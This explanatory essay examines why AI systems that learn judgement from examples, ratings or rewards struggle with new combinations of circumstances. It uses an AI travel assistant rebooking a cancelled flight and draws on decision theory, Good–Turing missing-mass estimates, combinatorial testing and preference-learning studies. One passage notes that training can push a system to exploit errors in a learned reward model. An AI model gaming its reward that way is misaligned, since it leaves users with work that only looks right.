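# Why novel situations are hard for AI judgement learned from past cases

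## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Many AI systems learn from examples how to make decisions. People show the system good answers, say which of two answers they prefer, or set up a program that scores results, and training adjusts the system until its choices do well by that standard. Once in use, the system encounters cases that nobody looked at beforehand. Some differ from the training cases only in trivial ways. Others combine circumstances in ways that change what the people affected would want, and the system still has to do something. Machine learning researchers have long studied the general problem, called distributional shift, in which the cases a system encounters in use differ from those it learned from. The problem is harder to define for judgement, because a new case can make it unclear what counts as a good result as well as what will happen.

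### A cancelled flight

Suppose a person has given an AI assistant access to their email, calendar and payment card. When an airline cancels their flight, the person tells the assistant to sort out the trip and then puts their phone away.

Real products come fairly close to this. Fox News' *8 seriously annoying tasks you can hand off to an AI agent* (2026) names ChatGPT Work, Meta Muse and Gemini Spark as agents that can watch flight prices and sort an inbox. Agents are starting to handle payment too. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes a live trial in which an AI travel agent searched for a flight, booked it, paid and obtained the ticket. The user approved the exact booking and price first, and any mismatch with the approval would have stopped the payment. The assistant in the example has more freedom, because its user has approved only the errand.

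The errand is also a hard one. Travelport's technology chief, whom Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, quotes from a discussion that the consultancy Cognizant presented, called unexpected disruptions the hardest part of servicing trips with AI. Even an instruction to book "within company policy", Mills notes, leaves open whose policy applies. "Sort out the trip" leaves open a great deal more. What the assistant ought to do depends on the answers to yes/no questions such as whether:

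1. a child is travelling
2. the employer pays
3. the event at the destination is a funeral
4. the event has a fixed start time
5. the traveller could attend by video
6. the traveller uses a wheelchair
7. a checked bag holds medicine the traveller needs tonight
8. a colleague had a seat on the same flight
9. someone is already driving to the airport to meet the traveller
10. the onward train is on a separate ticket
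11. missing the outbound flight voids the return
12. the airline has offered a free seat tomorrow
13. the law entitles the traveller to a refund
14. the hotel gives no refunds
15. the cheapest new route passes through a country that requires a visa
16. forecasters expect a storm in the morning
17. the traveller once wrote, in an email, "never another night flight"
18. the card is close to its limit
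19. the traveller shares the card with a partner
20. the traveller is out of reach for the next three hours
21. the airline with the best seat forbids AI agents to book

Each of these is a *feature*, meaning one respect in which situations differ. The *situation* is the list of all features of the case that could affect what should be done. The effect of one feature can depend on the others. For example, a night flight is a poor choice for someone who hates them, but it is probably right if they are travelling to a funeral at nine the next morning, unless a child is travelling too.

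The last feature on the list is real and recent. United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking for travellers, as CBS News reported in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, the airline changed its contract of carriage on 11 November 2026 to ban third-party agents it has not authorised, and reserved the right to cancel any reservation that breaks the ban. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the same autumn, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to Anthropic's system card. Its training data therefore cannot include the November rule, although an assistant built on the model could still find it by checking the airline's website.

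### What a decision needs

Decision theory has a standard way to write down the assistant's choice. Let x be an action open to it and θ (theta) a possible state of the world, such as "the morning flight leaves on time". Let p(θ) be the probability of that state, given what the assistant has observed, and u(x, θ) the *payoff*: how good or bad the result of action x in state θ is for the people whose preferences count. The best action is then

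the x that maximises Σ p(θ) · u(x, θ), with the sum running over all states θ.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from this formula and separate the skill of prediction, which supplies the probabilities, from what they call judgement, which supplies the payoffs. Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card transaction. If the bank knew for certain whether the transaction was fraudulent, it would need to know only that it is better to approve a legitimate payment and refuse a fraudulent one. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it would be to refuse a legitimate payment and how bad it would be to approve a fraudulent one.

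The cancelled flight works the same way. Say the assistant can either buy the last seat on another airline's flight tonight or accept a free seat on the original airline's flight tomorrow morning. The payoffs below are invented and use an arbitrary scale.

| Action | Morning flight runs | Morning flight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paid seat tonight | 80 | 80 |
| Free seat tomorrow, for a funeral | 100 | −300 |
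| Free seat tomorrow, for a routine meeting | 100 | 40 |

If the morning flight has a 10% chance of failing, the free seat is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 to someone going to a meeting, so the assistant should take it. For someone going to a funeral, the probabilities are the same but the payoffs differ. The free seat is worth only 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60, so the assistant should buy the seat tonight. If the chance of failure were 2%, the free seat would be worth 92 for the funeral and would again be the better choice. An assistant that knew for certain whether the morning flight would run would not need these calculations. For either event, it would take the free seat if the flight was going to run and buy the other seat if it wasn't. An assistant that knows only that the flight has a 10% chance of failing also needs to know how much worse it is to miss a funeral than a meeting. Even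 if it understood that, it could not tell which seat to take if it had no idea how likely the flight was to fail.

Feature 21 adds a new payoff and a new probability to the sum, and the right action depends on both. If tonight's paid seat is on an airline that may cancel bookings by AI agents, the traveller could give up the free seat and then learn at the gate that the ticket is void. If that payoff is −320 and its probability is c, the paid seat is now worth 80 − 400c, which is less than the free seat's 60 once c exceeds 5%.

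Agrawal and colleagues also ask what a decision-maker should do before working out the payoffs of a risky action. Suppose the risky action pays a high amount R with probability v and a low amount r otherwise, while a second action always pays a known amount S. The second action is at least as good whenever vR + (1 − v)r is no greater than S. A *safe default* is an action like the second one, with a known and acceptable result, that a decision-maker takes when the payoffs of the alternatives are unknown. For the cancelled flight, holding a refundable seat might be a safe default.

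Their model assumes that only people can work out payoffs. Developers of language models act as if that assumption is false, since much of a language model's training is in predicting what people value.

### How a system learns to judge

A language model first learns to predict text. Anthropic says it trained Claude Fable 5.1 on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Further training turned this text predictor into an assistant meant to follow the values in the company's "constitution". Anthropic also uses crowd workers for tasks such as choosing between answers.

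The simplest material for this later stage is the labelled example. For example, someone takes a message about a cancelled flight and writes the reply a good assistant would give. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that reply more probable, and repeats this for many pairs of messages and replies.

Comparing two replies is often easier than writing a good one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) built a training method on such comparisons. People pick the better of two short stretches of the system's behaviour, and a second network learns to give scores that agree with their picks. Meanwhile, the system trains to raise its predicted score. When the system is a language model, the second network is also a language model, known as a *reward model*. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model reduces the need for human raters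 by predicting scores that fit the comparisons people have already made. The usual formula puts the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores two points higher than B, that chance is about 88%.

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the result, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct or whether software passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to use such checks wherever they can. The program returns the same score every time and needs almost no compute, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation, and training can push a system to exploit its errors. The same work concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. In the case of the cancelled flight, a program can confirm that a valid ticket exists for the right city and date, but not that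 a night flight with a toddler was the right choice.

For tasks like that, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes an intermediate approach. A rubric breaks the quality of a reply into explicit criteria, a language model assesses each one, and the assessments combine into a single score. The score depends heavily on how well the model assesses each criterion, and a reply gets no credit for meeting a criterion that nobody thought to write down.

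In all the reward-based methods, the model produces several responses, each gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. So a response has to occur before a reward can strengthen it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) examine this process in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. In one experiment, they rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned the task after a slow start, but a smaller one that began at about 0.5% never did. They found that partial credit for near misses can overcome this obstacle, provided the credit is accurate.

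These procedures produce *learned judgement*, an ability to choose what to do that a system acquired from examples, human ratings or rewards and that nobody wrote out as rules.

### Inside and outside the training distribution

Clay and colleagues also give a formula for the aim of reward training, which is to maximise the average reward over prompts from a collection D, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Prompts outside D don't count towards this average, so the model's behaviour on them is a by-product of what it learned from prompts in D.

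A system's *training distribution* is the range of situations it learned from and how often each occurred. For a travel assistant, it might include thousands of ordinary delays, a few dozen cases involving a funeral, and perhaps one involving a funeral, a child, a shared card and a visa problem. A situation is *out of distribution* if the training distribution would almost never produce it.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues write p₀ for the training distribution and p* for the distribution in use. They want a system that, when the two differ, often performs well on p* and detects when it is performing badly. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings can fail at both, performing very poorly with background noise while remaining highly confident, as some of these researchers had seen. They also imagine a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet,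 finds one in an office, and tries to wash it with soap.

Covariate shift is a common simplifying assumption that only the mix of inputs changes, while the right answer to each input stays the same. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable. United's ban breaks it for any assistant that sees only the inbox and the calendar, because the right response to the same emails was a United seat in October but may be something else in late November.

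Plenty of novelty is harmless. An airport that opened last month is new to the model, but booking a flight there works as it does anywhere else. *Value-relevant novelty* changes what ought to be done, and an *untrained preference* is one that matters in the situation but that no training example or reward expressed. Amodei and colleagues describe how a designer can create such gaps when setting the objective, because an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest. For instance, if training rewarded only early arrival, nothing in it reflected the preferences of the partner who shares the card.

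### The argument in four premises

Mike Archbold raised this worry in an informal post to the AGI mailing list, a forum on artificial general intelligence, on 20 May 2022. The post contains no data and begins by asking whether its points are fair. Archbold suggests that people in AI tacitly count a judgement as correct if it matches earlier human judgements or earns reward, and so see no need to ask what it is based on. But real settings keep producing new variations, "each nuance bearing a thousand little preferences, values, probabilities" for which nobody specifically trained the system. In the formula, the preferences and values belong to u and the probabilities to p.

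Writing on the same list in January 2024, Archbold narrowed "judgement" to mean a decision "open to values within boundaries", as opposed to one that is immediately and objectively right or wrong. The puzzle is how a machine can gauge the boundaries when evidence is scarce. The cancelled flight fits this description well, since several ways of sorting out the trip would be acceptable and a few would be awful.

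Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. Situations multiply faster than data. Each further yes/no feature doubles the number of possible combinations, while training cases accumulate far more slowly.
2. New situations carry untrained preferences and probabilities. A new combination can change how much a result matters to someone, or make an event possible that has no track record.
3. Learned judgement works by similarity to past cases. The system responds to a new situation much as it learned to respond to the ones most like it.
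4. Similarity fails as situations diverge. The further a situation lies from the training cases, the less the right answer to the nearest of them reveals about the right answer now.

If all four premises hold, a system that learned its judgement from past cases will sometimes act wrongly in new combinations, and may be as confident there as in familiar ones. But each premise can be disputed separately. Someone might agree that situations multiply without limit but think that hardly any of the new ones change what ought to be done. Someone else might accept that they often do, but deny that the system relies on the nearest past case, because it can build an answer from parts it already knows or from reasons it learned along with the examples. Even someone who accepts every premise need not expect much harm if the assistant can recognise that it has never seen a funeral, a shared card and a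 hostile airline together, and waits three hours so that it can ask.

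## How many situations there are and how often a new one turns up

The premise is that situations multiply faster than data, because each added yes/no feature doubles the number of possible situations. Twenty features allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, situations, and thirty allow 1,073,741,824. The 21 questions about the cancelled flight allow over two million, and the list could easily be longer.

We can't tell how often a new situation turns up from the number of possible situations alone, but researchers sometimes argue directly from that number. In *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022) call the number of novel situations that an AI system such as a driverless car might meet "extremely large". They conclude that training for all of them would take an enormous amount of data and computing power, and that researchers should instead build systems that adapt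 quickly.

### Why the count proves little

Lavazza and Morasca (2021) point out in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* that it is easy to describe the set of all legal chess positions but much harder to describe the positions likely to arise in real games. The same is true of situations involving cancelled flights. For example, employers seldom pay for trips to funerals, so every situation that combines an employer-paid ticket with a funeral is rare.

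Suppose an assistant has a log of a million cases, each with 20 yes/no features. If every feature is present half the time, independently of the others, then all 1,048,576 possible situations are equally likely, and there is a 39% chance that the next case is a situation not in the log. If each feature is present only 5% of the time, that chance drops to about 0.3%. The number of possible situations is the same, but the 1,351 with at most three features present now make up 98% of cases.

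A situation can be new in ways that have little bearing on the values at stake. For example, whether a hotel gives refunds makes little difference to someone who has to be at a funeral in the morning.

### Missing mass

A better measure than the count is the *missing mass*, the probability that the next situation is of a kind never seen before. The obvious way to estimate probabilities from a log is to use each kind's share of past cases, but this gives every unseen kind a probability of zero. The Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does better:

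missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases seen)

The chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of cases in the log. Suppose we pick a logged case at random and treat it as the latest arrival. It counts as new if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, so the chance of picking a new case is that same fraction. If a log of 1,000,000 cases contains 120,000 kinds that occur once, the next case has about a 12% chance of being of a new kind.

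On average, the estimate is too high by less than 1/n, where n is the number of cases, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014). Here that is less than one in a million. But this result assumes that cases arrive independently and from a distribution that never changes. Neither is quite true of travel. One storm can cancel hundreds of flights together, and nobody could have used a log that ended in October 2026 to estimate how many November cases would involve United's ban on AI agents.

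The estimate can also fail when the distribution is fixed. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no estimator is accurate, relative to the size of the missing mass, for every distribution. Good–Turing does well when many rare kinds together make up a lot of the probability. It can do badly when the probabilities shrink very fast from one kind to the next, although new kinds are then uncommon.

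### How slowly more data helps

Statisticians call a distribution with many rare kinds heavy-tailed. A standard example is a power law, in which the i-th most common kind has a probability proportional to i^(−a). The tenth most common kind is 100 times rarer than the most common when a = 2, but only about 18 times rarer when a = 1.25, so a smaller a gives rare kinds more of the total probability.

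Ben-Hamou and colleagues give a theorem, due to the mathematician Samuel Karlin, that can be used to work out how fast the missing mass shrinks with more data. For a power law with a above 1, the number of kinds seen exactly once grows roughly as n^(1/a). Dividing that number by n gives the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, so the missing mass falls roughly as n^−(1 − 1/a). Halving it takes four times the data when a = 2, where the exponent is −1/2, and 2^5 = 32 times the data when a = 1.25, where the exponent is −1/5.

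The table starts from the log above, with its million cases and 12% chance of a new kind.

| Chance that the next case is of a new kind | Cases needed if a = 2 | Cases needed if a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1 million | 1 million |
| 6% | 4 million | 32 million |
| 3% | 16 million | about 1 billion |
| 1.2% | 100 million | 100 billion |

A developer can estimate which column applies from the log, because the share of distinct kinds that were seen only once approaches 1/a. If the million cases fall into 150,000 kinds and 120,000 of those were seen once, the share is 0.8 and a is about 1.25. Another formula from Ben-Hamou and colleagues then predicts that the next million cases will bring about 111,000 further kinds. If the tail is that heavy, collecting more data of the same sort reduces the rate of new situations very slowly.

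### How often people ask something new

Google says that 15% of the searches it sees every day are new. The share fell from 25% in 2007 to 15% by 2013, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022), and Google has reported the same figure several times since. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that this surprised John Mueller of Google, who had expected people to start repeating themselves at some point. He then thought that language models might push the figure up, but each recalculation gives about 15%.

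If searches came from a fixed distribution, the share of new ones should keep falling as Google's records grow, even with a heavy tail. Mueller says the figure stays flat because life keeps changing. If that is right, new searches appear about as fast as Google records old ones, and the formulas above overstate what more data can do.

Requests to chatbots seem to vary even more. Arena runs a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 of these comparisons from May to December 2024. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts weren't similar to any prompt from an earlier day. Many of the repeats were greetings or stock test questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry".

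The 75% depends on what counts as similar. Arena turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compared the lists by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, and treated two prompts as duplicates if they scored at least 0.7. Arena's staff chose that threshold by looking through examples, and a stricter one would have made more prompts count as new. Any estimate of missing mass has the same problem, because the share of cases that count as new can range from none to all depending on how much detail is used to describe them.

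Neither company measured value-relevant novelty. Their figures can overstate the number of new situations, because differently worded prompts can call for the same answer, or understate it, because a hundred travellers could all type "sort out the trip" and each be in a different situation. Still, the figures show that a widely used system keeps receiving requests unlike those on record, even after a great many.

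### Why rare cases are worth memorising

In a heavy-tailed log, a large share of cases are one of a kind. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows why a learner would be less accurate if it treated these cases as noise and concentrated on the common patterns.

Feldman models each category as a mixture of subgroups, some common and many rare. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species in different poses and settings. Feldman assumes that a learner often can't label a subgroup accurately until it has seen at least one example from it. A subgroup that appears once in n training cases may be so rare that it will hardly ever appear again, or it may have a frequency of around 1/n, in which case remembering its label will help with later cases. The learner can't tell which from a single example. When the distribution of subgroup frequencies has a heavy tail, subgroups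 with frequencies around 1/n make up a substantial share of all cases, so a learner has to memorise one-off examples, including ones that turn out to be useless, to get close to the best possible accuracy.

Here, a system has "memorised" an example if it is much more likely to give that example's recorded label when the example was in its training data than when it wasn't. The test is to train the system many times with the example and many times without it, and compare how often it gives that label.

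Feldman's numerical example uses 50,000 training cases drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has probability proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the cases are the only one of their kind, so by the Good–Turing estimate the next case has about a 17% chance of being new. A learner that must guess among ten equally common labels will get nine-tenths of those new cases wrong. Its overall error rate is then about 15%, which matches Feldman's figure for the best possible learner. A learner that fails to fit the one-off cases does about seven percentage points worse.

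Later work supports the theory, with conditions. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports supporting experiments on both images and language. The survey also warns that memorising can hurt accuracy when many labels are wrong. *SoK* (2023), another review, notes that systems memorise some rare examples that don't help with any test case. The theory also applies only if the data has a long tail. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) reports that if each category is one noisy group, a learner can reach the best possible accuracy without memorising the noisy examples.

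For the travel assistant, this means that a single training case with a funeral, a child, a shared card and a visa problem is worth remembering, even though a similar case may never come up again. Even if the assistant remembered every training case perfectly, it would still make errors on kinds of case that training missed. The number of these errors depends on Feldman's assumption that a model has to see a rare kind of case before it can judge it well. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare items can also help with new combinations.

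### The few-factor finding

Software testers have the same problem with combinations, and their experience is the best reason to think that the number of possible situations overstates the difficulty. A program with 20 inputs of ten possible values each has 10^20 combinations, too many to test. But a fault usually depends on only a few settings. For instance, a microwave oven's controller might fail whenever the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, whatever the other settings are.

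Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, looked at how many conditions had to hold together to trigger real failures. Kuhn worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the other two at NASA. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies:

- Of 109 faults behind recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have caught 97%. The most complex needed four conditions.
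- In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.
- In an automated planner that flew on a NASA spacecraft, testing all pairs caught over 80% of certain planning faults but only about half of the faults in the engine and interface.

No failure in the software reviewed needed more than six conditions to trigger it. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had still not seen one that needed seven, and NIST's *Our Research Program* now gives the same limit for thousands of failure reports.

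If only pairs of features matter, testers need very few cases. Twenty yes/no features form 190 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings (yes/yes, yes/no, no/yes and no/no), which makes 760 settings to cover. Each test case covers 190 of them, one for each pair. A set of cases that includes every setting of every pair is called a *covering array*. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) restates a 1973 theorem by Katona and by Kleitman and Spencer that gives the smallest possible size. Seven cases are enough for up to 15 yes/no features, and eight are enough for up to 35.

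In the first of the eight cases, every feature is a yes. In the other seven, each feature is a yes in exactly three cases, and no two features have the same three. There are 35 ways to choose three cases out of seven, so this allows up to 35 features. Any two features are both a yes in the first case. Since their sets of three differ, there is a case where only the first feature is a yes and another where only the second is. Together the two sets include at most six of the seven cases, so both features are a no in at least one case.

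Going from 20 features to 30 therefore multiplies the number of situations by 1,024, but the number of cases needed to cover all pairs stays at eight. Covering larger groups takes more cases, but the number of cases still grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

However, a tester only has to trigger each fault once and notice it. Eight cases are far too few for a learner, which has to work out how much each combination matters.

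### Does the finding hold for neural networks?

Two recent experiments point in different directions. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave four models questions about pictures, then degraded the pictures (by blurring them, for example), put typing errors in the questions, or did both. Pictures and questions each had five types of damage at four strengths, which made 40 single changes and 400 combinations per question. For two versions of the Qwen model, 26–29% of the questions answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes failed under at least one combination.

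A covering array for this set-up needs 25 joint tests to include every pair of values among four factors: the type and strength of the image damage, and the type and strength of the text damage. Arrays of this size found only 53–57% of the vulnerable Qwen questions. Many failures occurred only with a particular combination of all four factors. But such a failure can also be described as an interaction of two factors, which damaged picture and which damaged question were used, and covering every pair of those would take the full 400 tests. How many factors a failure involves depends partly on how someone divides the situation into features.

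Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and a colleague (2026) had more success with small combinations in *TestifAI*. They tested image and language classifiers under one or two changes at a time, and trained a second model to predict accuracy under three or four. Its predictions of overall accuracy were off by less than 7%.

The two results are compatible, because overall accuracy can be predictable even when individual failures aren't. In Wan and Wang's experiment, fewer than 0.6% of the Qwen models' joint tests failed on questions that had passed all the single tests, but the failures affected more than a quarter of those questions. A developer can therefore learn a lot about how often an assistant will go wrong by testing small combinations, but those tests are a less reliable guide to whether it will go wrong on a particular traveller's trip.

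### Do preferences interact only a few at a time?

In both experiments the right answer stayed the same, and the researchers tested whether the model still gave it. The question for preferences is instead how many features it takes to change the right answer. The software studies don't settle this, and Kuhn and colleagues wanted many more studies before anyone applied their finding even to other classes of software.

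The choice of a night flight depended on the traveller's dislike of such flights, the funeral, its start time and the child. This suggests that preferences sometimes involve at least four features at once, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

Premise 1 depends heavily on how many features interact to determine the right action. In the log of a million cases, where each of 20 features is present 5% of the time, any two features occur together in about 2,500 cases, any three in about 125, and any four in about six. A given set of five occurs together only 0.3 times on average, and nearly three-quarters of such sets never occur. If preferences never depend on interactions among more than three features, the log has plenty of examples of every combination that matters, even though most of the million possible situations are missing. But if five features together often change the right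 action, most of the combinations that do so are absent from the log.

Even then, only about 0.26% of cases have five or more of the features, but an assistant that handled a million cancelled trips would meet about 2,600 of them. Real features also cluster more than this calculation assumes, since a traveller with one problem often has several.

All of these calculations assume the list of features is already known. Eight cases can cover every pair of features on a list of 20, but only if someone has written the list. United's ban added a new feature, and no case from before November shows how it combines with a funeral, a child or any other feature on the list.

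## Preferences and values that training leaves open

Even a feature that everyone knows about may have no effect on what a system learns. Suppose people scored thousands of past trips, a travel assistant learned from the scores, and no child was travelling on any of those trips. The simplest model of a payoff is a weighted sum:

payoff = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Each x is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if absent, and each weight w is how much that feature adds to or subtracts from the payoff. If x₁ stands for a child and is always 0, then w₁x₁ is 0 whatever w₁ is. Weights of −5 and −500 therefore fit the scores equally well, and another million trips without children would not help choose between them. Statisticians call such a weight *unidentified*.

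Two features that always occur together cause a similar problem. If every traveller going to a funeral was also out of reach for hours, the scores determine the sum of the two weights but not how much each feature contributes. The assistant would have no basis for judging a trip by someone who is going to a funeral but can be reached by phone.

Comparisons leave even more open, because a choice between two options depends only on the difference between their payoffs. The child travels whichever seat the assistant books, so w₁ appears in both payoffs and cancels out. The child can change the right choice only through an *interaction*, such as the extra hardship of a night flight with a toddler. In the funeral example, the paid seat tonight was worth 80 and the free seat tomorrow was worth 60. If the hardship lowers the payoff by h, the paid seat is worth 80 − h, and the free seat is better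 once h exceeds 20. A log with no child travellers fits h = 5 and h = 50 equally well.

If the log contains no children, training leaves h at its starting value. The usual method adjusts each number in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the errors on the training cases, and here changing h has no effect on those errors. If the starting value is zero, the assistant ignores the child. A language model has a better starting point because it has already learned from a great deal of text about toddlers and night flights. It also has no separate number for h, so training on other cases can improve or worsen how it treats children. Its choice may well be sensible, but it hasn't been checked against anyone's scores.

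### When the answers on offer are all alike

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found this problem in the data that developers use to train chatbots. Raters usually choose among a few answers written by a model, so they can express a preference only if the answers differ in that respect. When someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one. If all the answers are secular, the raters' choices can't show which of them wanted a religious one.

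Researchers showed 15,000 people in five countries requests with several answers, written to express different values, and asked them to choose among the answers. They then gave the same requests to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the values in the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four answers sampled from a model in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time.

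Next, the researchers tried to train two models towards particular values, using an existing collection of requests and four common methods. A language model picked the preferred answer in each set of answers and later judged the results. With ordinary sets, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only slightly more often than chance. For each request, they then asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". Training on these sets raised the win rates to about 70–90%.

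The models could already write religious answers, so the problem was that the ordinary data lacked variation. The remedy took little effort, and the instruction didn't name the values that the researchers tested. But it left the situations unchanged, and if no request mentions a child, more varied answers can't show how much a child matters.

### How many numbers there are to learn

How much training can leave open depends on how features combine to determine the payoff. With 20 yes/no features, a payoff that adds up each feature's separate effect has 20 weights and a constant. Allowing every pair to interact adds 190 numbers, and allowing every group of three adds another 1,140. If features can interact in any way, each of the 1,048,576 possible situations needs its own payoff.

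| How features affect the payoff | Numbers to learn | Left open if one feature never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds a fixed amount | 21 | 1 |
| Pairs can also interact | 211 | 20 |
| Groups of three can also interact | 1,351 | 191 |
| Any combination can matter | 1,048,576 | 524,288 |

A learner needs at least as many suitably varied cases as there are numbers to learn, and more if the scores are noisy. It can't fill in the last row even from a log of a million trips.

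In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested whether language models allow for interactions between preferences and circumstances, such as when someone who dislikes night flights needs to take one to a funeral. They built 1,227 pairs of situations in which a user's stored preference and request stay the same, but only one situation calls for acting on the preference. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. They can afford it in one situation, but in the other their wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn.

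The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. When the models wrote their own replies, both replies suited their situations in only 3.6–18.3% of scored pairs. In 71–92% of pairs, a model used the preference both times. Claude Opus 5 told the user who had little credit to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Given four ready-made replies, Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee for the user who could afford nothing else. Seven of the eight models were clearly more likely to pick the reply that followed the preference when following it was appropriate than when it wasn't. The models seem to recognise many of these interactions but fail to act on them when they write their own replies. Another language model wrote the pairs, so the results don't show how often circumstances override a preference in real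 use.

### What open payoffs cost

Agrawal and colleagues offer a way to work out what a decision-maker loses when some payoffs remain unknown. Their full model keeps the safe action, which pays S, and the risky action, which pays R with probability v and r otherwise in each state. In this model, the decision-maker can also find out what the risky action pays in a given state by thinking about that state.

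Thinking takes time. Each period of thought succeeds with probability λ (lambda), and each period of delay multiplies the eventual payoff by δ (delta), which is less than 1. Summing over all the times at which success might come, the decision-maker can expect to keep this fraction of the payoff:

λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

If a day's thought has an even chance of success and a day's delay costs a ninth of the payoff, λ̂ is 0.9.

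If R = 10, S = 5, r = 0 and v = 0.4, someone who takes the risky action without judging it gets 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so the safe action, which pays 5, is better. Someone who knows the payoffs takes the risky action when it pays 10 and the safe one otherwise, which gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 on average.

Agrawal and colleagues then suppose that there are N states, which they divide into three groups:

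- **States 1 to k** are common enough that someone has already worked out the best action and programmed it into the machine. For the travel assistant, this might be a short delay before a routine meeting.
- **States k + 1 to m** are rarer. The machine can recognise them, but a person has to judge the payoffs when they arise, at the cost of some delay. An example might be a funeral and a shared card.
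- **The remaining states** are ones that the machine can't tell apart. Judging them is not worthwhile, so the decision-maker takes the safe action.

Suppose that 200 states are already programmed, people can judge another 300, and all 1,000 states are equally likely. The average payoff is

(200 × 7 + 300 × 0.9 × 7 + 500 × 5) / 1,000 = 5.79

If the number of states doubles to 2,000 and the extra ones all belong to the last group, the average falls to about 5.40. Adding more of these states brings the average closer to 5 but never below it. The example treats all states as equally likely, which makes it harsher than most real work, where the programmed states would account for more of the cases.

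In this model, the decision-maker misses some gains in new situations but comes to no harm, provided it defaults to the safe action. If an assistant instead takes the risky action in every state that nobody has judged, those states yield 4 on average, and the overall average falls to 5.29 with 1,000 states and about 4.6 with 2,000. With more than 1,290 states, the assistant does worse than one that always plays safe without using judgement.

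### Can a model work out the payoffs?

Agrawal and colleagues have people judge the states in the middle group, which takes time. If language models can now predict what people want, they could judge many of those states without the delay.

AI models predict groups well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares predicted and actual distributions of survey answers using total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, was off by about 6% on opinion surveys and about 3% on a set of new questions. So models can predict a preference that nobody expressed in training, at least for a whole population.

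Individuals are harder to predict, and a common way of reporting the results can hide this. Researchers build a "digital twin" of a person by giving a language model many of that person's answers and asking it to predict others. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that they often divide the twin's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. For one set of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions, twins were right about 72% of the time, which becomes 88% after this division.

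But a twin can score well by giving the answer that most people give. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used 12 behavioural experiments on the same group to test whether the twins could predict who would differ from the average for their experimental condition. The median correlation between the predicted and actual differences was 0.028, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people, the twins' average effect was close to the human one, but the correlation was 0.003. Results were better in a test on political attitudes, where each person's party was known and relevant, but the best model, GPT-5.4, still averaged only 0.222.

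Other work supports this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that, on personality questionnaires, models often stay close to general expectations about how people score, even when their average error is low. In *Rushes* (2026), GPT-5 was given a user's past choices and had to predict which of four options the user picked. It was right 34% of the time, while always guessing the most popular option was right 36% of the time.

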